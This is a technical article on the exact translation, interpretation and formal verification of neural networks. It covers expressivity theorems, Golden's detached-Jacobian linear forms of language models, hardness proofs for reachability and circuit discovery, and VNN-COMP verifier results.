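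All these theorems describe what a class of models can express. They apply equally to trained models and models with random weights, so we cannot use them to determine which algorithm a particular model has learned. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models have a maximum. For any function on texts up to a fixed length, some constant-depth circuit can compute it, because the circuit can be a lookup table. Membership in TC0 therefore does not rule out any behaviour of a single model within its maximum length.

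An equivalence guarantees that each model in the class has a formula, but the formula may be too large to use. In the counting translation above, fixing the query gave us one comparison of counts. If a query consists of 64 8-bit numbers, it has 2^512, or about 10^154, possible values, and a direct translation needs separate comparisons for each value. A cleverer translation might be much shorter, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. The parentheses formula is short because we started from the formula and built the transformer to match.

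Compilers automate this easier direction. C-RASP is a variant of RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can test interpretability methods on these transformers because they already know the correct explanation of how each one works.

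Converting a transformer's weights into a program is harder. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained transformers on tasks such as sorting short lists, then converted them automatically into Python programs. This worked because they restricted the architecture before training so that every part would correspond to a simple rule. The method does not work on ordinary language models, which lack these restrictions.

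Confirming a theoretical prediction about a network's accuracy also doesn't extract the program it runs. In the block experiments, the four-layer network for L_6 was as accurate as the theory predicted it could be, but Yang and colleagues measured only its outputs. The network may therefore use a different method from the formula in the proof, and that method may fail on texts longer than the ones they tested.

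## Is there an exact linear form of a large language model?

Fixing the activation pattern of a ReLU network gives a linear function, plus a constant, that holds on a whole polyhedron of inputs. Current language models have no such polyhedra. An exact linear formula exists for any single text and can be computed for models with billions of parameters, but it holds only for that text.

### The parts that curve

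Three kinds of parts in current language models are not piecewise linear:

| Part | What it computes | Why it is not piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax weights times values | The weights are smooth curves, and they multiply other functions of the input |
| Normalisation | A vector divided by its typical size | The divisor depends on the input |
| Gated activation | For example, x·sigmoid(x) | The gate, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a smooth curve |

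Normalisation keeps the vectors inside the model at a standard size. Dividing each vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), whereas a linear function's output for (6, 8) would be double its output for (3, 4). Language models usually divide by the root mean square of the entries, which is the length times a fixed factor, and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

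The function x·sigmoid(x) is called Swish. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Replacing Swish with ReLU would not make SwiGLU piecewise linear, because the product of two weighted sums of the input is quadratic.

Softmax, Swish and this kind of normalisation are analytic functions, which means their values on any small region determine their values everywhere. If a network built only from these functions and linear layers were linear on some small region, it would be linear everywhere. Such a network is not linear everywhere, so it has no linear regions.

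### Curved boundaries without softmax

Attention that picks only the top-scoring position avoids softmax, and its output is a linear function of the position it picks. But the boundaries between input regions where it picks different positions can be curved, because each score is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the input.

Suppose the last position in a text holds the vector (p, q), an earlier position holds (1, 0), and attention scores are dot products with the last position's vector. The earlier position then scores p, and the last position scores p² + q². These scores are equal on the circle p² + q² = p, which has radius 1/2 and center (1/2, 0). Inside the circle, the earlier position scores higher, so attention selects it and outputs (1, 0). Outside, attention outputs (p, q). Both formulas are affine, like those of a ReLU network, but the boundary between them is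 curved, so no finite list of polyhedra can describe the function exactly.

### An exact quadratic program

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, found an exact encoding for a modified transformer. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold makes the resulting weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. They also removed the division from the normalisation layers and used ordinary ReLU layers instead of gated ones.

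The encoding uses 0-1 variables and big-M constraints to sort the scores and mark which positions get a positive weight. The rest of the model still multiplies variables together (queries by keys, and attention weights by values), so the result is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which is harder to solve than a MILP.

The test model warned drivers when a car was about to leave its lane, using 14 measurements at each of ten moments. It had one transformer layer and about 1,600 neurons. Even though only the last moment's measurements could change, the program had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. On five test inputs, the solver took 2,367 seconds on average. Tighter bounds on sparsemax and a search that started with the smallest changes reduced the average to 223 seconds.

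The modifications did not reduce accuracy on this task, which was 98.3%, compared with 98.0% for softmax and standard normalisation. The transformers were more accurate than similar-sized ReLU networks without attention, but less robust. When 100 robustness questions were verified for each type, the ReLU networks were robust every time and the transformers 69 times.

This encoding cannot be applied to an existing language model, because it describes a network with different parts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) write in *Vertex-Softmax* that exact methods of this kind do not scale to dense softmax attention.

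### Freezing the curved parts at one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) instead leaves the model unchanged but considers only one input at a time. It starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If a ReLU network has no biases, its formula in each region has no constant term, so multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly.

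Multiplying a transformer's Jacobian at an input by that input does not reproduce the output, because of operations such as normalisation. Normalisation maps (3, 4) and all its positive multiples, such as (6, 8), to (0.6, 0.8), so its derivative at (3, 4) in the direction of (3, 4) is zero. Multiplying its Jacobian at (3, 4) by (3, 4) therefore gives (0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

Golden's solution is to write each operation as a factor that depends on the input, times the input itself, and to treat the factor as a constant when differentiating:

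- In normalisation, the divisor is frozen. At (3, 4), the layer becomes multiplication by 1/5.
- In Swish, sigmoid(x) is frozen, and in SwiGLU, the whole Swish factor.
- In attention, the softmax weights are frozen. The values that they multiply are already linear in the layer's input.

Differentiating what remains gives the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix J_i for each input token (a word or piece of a word). The sum of the products J_i·x_i, where x_i is the vector for token i, equals the model's output embedding, the vector from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities. The method needs linear layers without biases, which many open-weight models have.

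The first version of the paper, Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covers models up to Llama 3.3 70B, quantised to about four bits per weight. The relative error is about 10^-6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-3 in 16-bit arithmetic. The final version covers models up to Qwen 3 14B and reports errors below 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, so it comes from rounding, and the identity is exact in real arithmetic.

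Each new text requires computing new matrices, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds with Qwen 3 14B.

### What the matrices contain

Golden analysed the matrices with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of one input direction and one output direction. Each pair has a strength called a singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B.

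Golden interprets a direction by listing the tokens whose vectors are most similar to it. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its strongest output directions decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". Its input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the text. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B predict "Golden" for the same text, and some directions in their later layers also decode to that word.

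These findings are less informative than they seem, because a matrix built from the input and output alone has the same properties. For any input vector x and output vector y, the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y. Its stable rank is exactly 1, its input direction is the token's own vector, and its output direction is the model's output, so its directions would also decode to "bridge" and "most". With several tokens, we can give each an equal share of the output and build its matrix the same way.

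The weaker directions and the middle layers are better evidence, since this simple matrix cannot explain them. In Qwen 3 14B, they decode to words such as "highway", "coast", "span" and "deck", which appear in neither the text nor the prediction. But they also decode to "Saddam", "Elvis" and "parliament", so it is easy to pick out only the words that fit.

### Moving away from the input

An explanation should also help to predict what happens when the input changes. We can test this on Swish alone. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881, so the frozen form is 0.881·x. The derivative of Swish there is 1.091, because sigmoid(x) also increases with x. The tangent line has this slope, plus a constant that makes it equal Swish at x = 2.

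| Computed at | Used at | Swish | Frozen form | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.238 | −0.238 | −0.238 |
| −2 | −1.9 | −0.247 | −0.226 | −0.247 |

From 2 to 2.1, the frozen form predicts only about four fifths of the true increase. At −2, it predicts a rise where the function falls. The tangent line is right to three decimals in both cases. It also matches the function exactly at the starting point, so the ordinary Jacobian reproduces a model's output as long as we include the constant. But the frozen form can be better for large changes. For example, it is exact at 0, where the tangent line is far off.

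Freezing the attention weights also omits part of the true Jacobian. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) explains that the omitted term describes how these weights change with the input, and that freezing them is exact only when this term is zero. If we replace "bridge" with another word, the model may attend to different positions, but the frozen matrices keep the old weights.

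Golden acknowledges that the match holds only at the input where the matrices were computed, and that the matrices would be very different a short distance away. The final version therefore replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". Golden adds that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always sequences of tokens, with no obvious need to study the space between them. That is a fair reply to the example of 2 and 2.1, but not to the example of replacing a word, since the new text is also a real input and needs its own matrices.

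### How many matrices fit one input?

Agreement at one point is weak evidence because infinitely many matrices give the same output there. If a function sends (1, 1) to 2, the coefficients could be (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) or any other pair that sums to 2. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, but matching the output gives only 3,072 equations for all the tokens' matrices combined.

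In a ReLU region, by contrast, the same formula must hold for every input in the region. In the running example, any three non-collinear points in one triangle determine both coefficients and the constant. A one-point match is an exact reformulation only if the stated domain is that single input.

For a chosen input, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces parts of an image-generating transformer with simpler ones, freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors, and adds the remaining error as a constant. This constant guarantees that the replacement matches the original on that input, however poor the simpler parts are.

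The best reply is that Golden's matrices are built from the attention weights, divisors and gates the model actually used, so they are not arbitrary. In a 2026 comment on another method, Golden argues that the matrices therefore capture exactly how the model computes its output for a particular input, and calls them "exact and not approximations".

This reply excludes the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|², but it still allows more than one exact linear form. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron computes Swish(x1)·x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. Its output is 5.285. If we freeze Swish(x1), as Golden does, the coefficients on x1 and x2 are 0 and 1.762, so the whole output is attributed to x2. If we freeze sigmoid(x1) and x2 instead, the coefficients are 2.642 and 0, and the whole output is attributed to x1. Both versions are exact and use only the neuron's own factors.

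The frozen factors also contain much of what we want to explain. For example, the matrices show what the model did with the word "bridge" after attending to it, but not why it attended to that word.

### Tests that change the model

Changing part of the model and observing the result is a stronger test than reproducing an output. Golden computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the vectors of a different text, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also included the bridge, in texts about Arizona and New York.

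Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture the model's representations, but there are only three pilot examples, and they apply the matrix to a text for which it is not exact. If one output direction dominates the matrix, the matrix maps almost any vector to roughly that direction, so the experiment is mainly evidence that this direction represents the bridge.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four unusually large activations to zero before the full-attention layers, then either recalculated the normalisation divisor or froze it at its old value. Freezing the divisor raised a smaller model's average benchmark score from 4.5% to 15.2% but lowered a larger model's from 28.9% to 22.3%. So once the activations change, a model with a frozen divisor can behave quite differently from the real model, which recalculates it.

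The other study supports methods like Golden's. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) tried to predict the results of activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another text and measures the effect on the output. Instead of ordinary derivatives, they used coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the parts of the network using rules that can make the shares add up to the total. For one set of layers in GPT-2 Large, their predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary derivatives. Patching can change an activation by a large amount, like the move from 2 to 0 in the table, where the tangent line was inaccurate. But they tested a different method on an older model, so the result does not validate the detached Jacobian itself.

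Ordinary derivatives can also pass such tests. Golden's comment concerns J-Lens, an Anthropic method that averages ordinary Jacobians over many texts to find directions that represent concepts. J-Lens does not reproduce any particular output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that swapping the directions for an unstated intermediate step, such as the country in a question about its capital, changed the model's answer. The reviewer's own test on Qwen 3.6 27B gave less clear results, since swapping the final answer worked better. The review also cautions that J-Lens finds the concepts a model stores but provides little information about how the model computes them.

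## Why do exact answers become intractable?

An exact translation of a network preserves all of its outputs, so any question about those outputs has the same answer for the translation as for the network. If we could quickly translate every network into a form in which some question is easy to answer, we could answer that question quickly for every network. So if a question is hard for networks, any exact translation that makes it easy must be slow to produce or huge for some networks.

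Verifiers mostly check whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. A translation that avoided the trade-off would therefore prove that P = NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Where each translation falls

| Form | Size | Does any allowed input give a forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program with big-M constraints | In proportion to the network | NP-hard |
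| Complementarity problem with unknown inputs | In proportion to the network | NP-hard |
| Completely positive program | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Circuit of logic gates | In proportion to the network, for a fixed number format | NP-hard |
| List of regions, or complete decision tree | Exponential for some networks | One linear program per region or leaf |
| Decision diagram | Exponential for some networks | Time in proportion to the diagram |
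| Table for n inputs of 0 or 1 | 2^n rows | Read the rows |
| Detached Jacobian | One matrix per token | No answer, because it covers only one input |

A network can be written as a difference of two convex functions, g − h, and the difficulty of minimizing it depends on how we write h. If we write both functions as nested maximums, the formula is about as long as the network, and finding its minimum is NP-hard. If we instead write h as a single maximum of affine functions, we can find the minimum by solving one linear program for each affine function, but there can be exponentially many of them.

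A larger formulation is not always easier to solve. The ideal description of a neuron with n inputs needs 2^n inequalities, and a solver still has to branch when the network has several neurons. But a slow translation can be worthwhile if the result is used to answer many questions. Shi and colleagues compiled each digit classifier once, then used the result to find explanations, identify pixels the classifier ignored, and compute average robustness.

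### A logic formula inside a network

Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired errors in that proof and showed that even very simple networks are hard to check. The version of the proof here follows their longer article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

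The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a series of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X0 ∨ X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (¬X0 ∨ X1 ∨ ¬X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3)

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true, and one ReLU neuron for each clause. In the second clause, the values of the three statements add up to (1 − x0) + x1 + (1 − x2). The neuron computes how far this sum falls short of 1:

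c2 = ReLU(1 − (1 − x0) − x1 − (1 − x2)) = ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)

The clause is false only when X0 and X2 are true and X1 is false. In that case c2 is 1, and for the other seven combinations it is 0.

The clause neurons are not enough, because the inputs can be fractions. If every input is 1/2, the statements in any clause add up to 3/2, so no clause neuron turns on, even for a formula with no solution. The network therefore also computes |x − 1/2| for each input, as ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x). This reaches its maximum, 1/2, only when x is 0 or 1. The output is

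y = |x0 − 1/2| + |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + |x3 − 1/2| − c1 − c2 − c3

The output y reaches 2 only if all four inputs are 0 or 1 and all three clauses are true. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) meets both conditions, while (1, 0, 1, 0) violates the second clause and gives y = 1. For n variables and m clauses, the network has one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons, here 11, and can be written down quickly. A fast test of whether y can reach n/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

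We can also read this as a question about local robustness. When every input is 1/2, the output is 0. If an output of 2 or more means class 1 and each input may change by up to 1/2, the network is robust at that point exactly when the formula has no solution.

A solver can take a long time on this network's integer program. When every input is 1/2, the relaxation allows each of the eight neurons in the absolute values to output 1/4, so y can be 2 whatever the clauses are. The solver therefore has to branch on whether each input is above or below 1/2. With 100 variables there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

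Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, the sum is 0.

The proof also has to show that the question is in NP. An input with a forbidden output could serve as the certificate, but Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that every such input needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the certificate instead. With the pattern fixed, a linear program finds a suitable input, and a standard theorem guarantees that one exists with a reasonable number of digits.

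The question stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. It can be answered in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of activation patterns to try. Fixing the number of inputs also helps, at least when the number of layers is fixed too, because the number of linear regions then grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

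### Counting regions and comparing networks

Listing a network's regions takes a long time if there are many, but counting them might be quicker. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even with one hidden layer. They build on a known #P-complete problem, which is to count the ways to give every edge of a graph a direction without creating a cycle. For a triangle, the network is

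ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x1 − x3)

Each neuron stands for an edge of the triangle and is on if the first of its two inputs is larger. Only six of the eight on/off patterns occur, because the other two would require a cycle such as x1 > x2 > x3 > x1. The network therefore has six regions, one for each way to direct the triangle's edges without forming a cycle.

It is easy to decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. Under the four definitions that depend only on the function, we check whether the bends cancel, as they do in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. With two hidden layers, the same question is NP-complete under those definitions. Stargalla and colleagues show the hardness by turning a formula into a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise rises above 0 near each solution.

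A formula can be turned into a network with three hidden layers that has 1 linear region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 if it has one, where n is the number of inputs to the network. Any estimate that is always within a smaller factor of the true number would distinguish the two cases, so finding such an estimate is NP-hard. For networks with one hidden layer, it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can approximate the number well.

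These constructions also matter for checking exact rewritings. Deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete with two. There may therefore be no quick way to check that a smaller network is an exact rewriting of a larger one. The translations in the earlier sections avoid this problem because a proof shows that the method itself always preserves the network's function.

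Activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions can all be counted in polynomial space. To count activation regions, the algorithm tries one pattern at a time and stores only a running total. For affine regions, it must also avoid counting the same formula twice, so it goes through every set of coefficients up to a certain length and checks whether any pattern produces it. Both procedures can take exponential time. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm for counting convex regions is certain to finish.

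### Transformers and texts of any length

For a transformer, the corresponding question is whether any text makes it answer yes, where "yes" could stand for a harmful answer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that this question is undecidable for a class of idealised transformers that theorists often study, so no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. These transformers' attention averages the highest-scoring positions, and their position encodings can grow without limit.

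The proof uses a tiling problem with a finite set of tile types, rules about which types can be neighbours, and required types for the first and last tiles. The problem is to decide whether some triangle of tiles, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, obeys the rules. No algorithm can decide this for every set of rules.

A text can list the tiles row by row, so that the fourth tile is below the second and the fifth is below the third. A transformer with four layers can work out each tile's row from its position, attend to the next tile and the tile below, and check the rules. It accepts only texts that describe a correct triangle, so an algorithm that decides whether a transformer accepts any text would also solve the tiling problem. Trying longer and longer texts will find an accepted text if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

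Limits on the text or the arithmetic make the question decidable:

| Transformers | Limit on the text | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, even with only O(log n) bits per number | None | Undecidable |
| Idealised | At most n symbols, with running time measured against n | NP-complete |
| Idealised | At most n symbols, with running time measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
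| Fixed number of bits, repeating position encodings | None | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position encodings | None | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking the proof of a "yes" answer may take exponential time. It is provably larger than P, so NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. A transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish all very long texts. If it accepts any text, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, so a search for an accepted text can stop at that length.

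A deployed language model has a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so the undecidability result does not apply to it. We could in principle try every text, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 texts of just 100 tokens. Anyone who finds a harmful text can prove that one exists by running the model once, but there may be no short proof that none exists. The undecidability result rules out a sound and complete verifier for the whole idealised class at every length, but not a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". The hardness proofs rely on attention that picks the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave the softmax case open.

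*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) measures the trade-off between size and ease of checking for transformers whose attention picks a single position. We can translate each of these transformers exactly into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes a position by what holds since an earlier position or until a later one. We can then turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the text once. Checking whether an automaton accepts at least one text is easy, but for some transformers the smallest equivalent formula is exponentially larger than the transformer, and the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

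The proof uses transformers that accept only texts made of numbered blocks, such as 0000 to 1111 for four-bit numbers. N-bit numbers give 2^N blocks, enough to store the memory of a simulated computer. Such a computer can run for a number of steps doubly exponential in N, and the shortest accepted text must record the whole run. If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, so an automaton that accepts the same texts as the transformer needs at least doubly exponentially many states. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can take an exponential amount of memory.

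### The smallest part that explains a behaviour

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. I will call it a subcircuit to distinguish it from a circuit of logic gates.

 

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, determined how hard it is to find subcircuits in feedforward networks:

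| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k neurons from a given set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a subcircuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

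The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is probably larger. The first task belongs there because even checking a proposed subcircuit on all inputs is hard. The task stays hard even if the network's depth is limited or the subcircuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

The last task is easy because a binary search solves it. We put the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them from the front. The output is right when no neurons are removed, and we assume it is wrong when all are, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. The search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The remaining subcircuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods find subcircuits of this kind, which would explain why some fail on new inputs.

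Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for subcircuits of image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network's output under every small change to an image. They place the network and the subcircuit side by side, give both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference. The search removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the verifier can prove the bound. They compared this with a search that tests only sampled images:

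| Images | Sampling: seconds | Sampling: components | Sampling: holds under all small changes | Proof: seconds | Proof: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.01 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 | 6.8 |

The proven subcircuits are only slightly larger, but on CIFAR-10 they took almost 13,000 times as long to find.

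Removing one component at a time can also stop when several components could still be removed together. Suppose three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the output is their XOR. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing either copy changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful subcircuit unfaithful, and they give conditions that guarantee this property. They also compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest subcircuit. In some runs the search found a subcircuit of exactly that size, so no smaller one exists, even though finding a smallest subcircuit is hard in general.

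### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness proof only has to show that some networks are difficult to analyze, and the proofs here use networks that encode logic formulas or graphs. Training might never produce similar networks. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large practical problems.

The strongest evidence for this reply comes from networks trained to be easy to verify. The largest MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 312 undecided neurons on average, which leaves about 10^94 on/off combinations. The solver still took less than a minute per image. It ruled out nearly all the combinations without trying them, which no worst-case theorem predicts.

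Networks without such training provide contrary evidence. In the attacks by Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, tripling the number of hidden neurons made the integer-program solver take more than a thousand times as long. Adolfi and colleagues also think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that makes subcircuits easy to find. They cite search methods that disagree with one another or find unfaithful subcircuits. This is weaker evidence, because a better method might succeed.

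Stargalla and colleagues hope that trained networks have few enough regions to allow faster counting algorithms. But their proof shows that even a few regions can be hard to count, because finding them can be as hard as finding a formula's solutions.

Making networks easier to verify can also make them less accurate, as Jia and Rinard found with their binarised networks. Success on such networks shows that people can avoid the worst case by design, but a network trained only for accuracy may still be hard to verify.

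## How large a network has been verified, and for what property?

A record for the largest verified network means little without the property and the allowed inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of the competition's questions about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of those about image transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

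### Fast bounds and exact cases

The leading verifiers use a relaxation for speed and the neurons' exact on/off cases for completeness.

The running example shows how α,β-CROWN does this. Let each coordinate of the input (1, 0) change by up to 0.4 without leaving the unit square. Then x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, so the sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The only undecided neuron is h2 = ReLU(s − 1), and the output is f = s − 2·h2. The verifier places h2 between two linear functions:

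- h2 ≤ (s − 0.6)/2
- h2 ≥ α·(s − 1), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper function gives f ≥ 0.6, which is the true minimum. The lower function gives f ≤ s − 2α·(s − 1). This upper bound is s when α = 0 and 2 − s when α = 1, and both can reach 1.4. When α = 1/2, the bound is 1 for every s, which is the true maximum. In a larger network, every undecided neuron has its own α, and the verifier improves them all by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound.

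If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits on an undecided neuron. In the branch where h2 is off, f equals s, and the input ranges alone only give an upper bound of 1.4. But s cannot exceed 1 in this branch, so 1 − s is never negative, and the verifier can add any positive multiple of it to the upper bound. This gives f ≤ s + β·(1 − s), and setting β = 1 gives f ≤ 1. These steps need no linear-program solver, and a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many branches at once. When a branch has no undecided neurons left, the network is linear there and needs no relaxation.

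For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the full MILP and its own tight bounds to a solver. PyRAT splits the input ranges instead of the neurons when a network is small. NeuralSAT uses a technique from SAT solvers to record contradictions, so that it does not retry combinations of neuron states that cannot occur.

### The competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organizers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost, then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related questions) gets 100.

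Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 questions. These are some of the scores in the main tracks of both years:

| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Questions settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
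| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,344 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | 2,279 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,814 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,726 | 78% |
| NNV | 796 | 1,150 | 59% |
| CORA | 987 | 1,056 | 53% |
| SuperSimple | Did not enter | 665 | 46% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then computes linear bounds without splitting. Nearly half the questions therefore need no exact case analysis.

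A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it. It combines linear bounds, MILP solving and splitting on a GPU. In the main track, the organizers recorded no wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Vibecheck, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

The competition does not require tools to support a "robust" answer with a proof that a separate program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Without such proofs, a wrong "robust" answer is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark tests for these errors with networks that contain hidden counterexamples. In 2025, all 50 of its questions had a counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples,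 but its developers had designed the benchmark.

### Why parameter counts mislead

These are α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from 2025:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100% |
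| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the designers of the last two benchmarks removed images that a basic bound method could verify. Even so, networks with more parameters are not always harder to verify.

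The number of inputs matters because a verifier can cut a small input space into pieces. Halving both input ranges of a lattice network ten times gives about a million squares, but halving each of 3,072 pixel ranges once gives 2^3,072 boxes.

The size of the allowed change matters too. Some VGG16 questions change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the early neurons unchanged. In the MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 99% of the questions about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognize objects in a room, but the camera could move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees.

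Verification tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise pilots which way to turn. When Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2017, some questions took days to settle and the runs on others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

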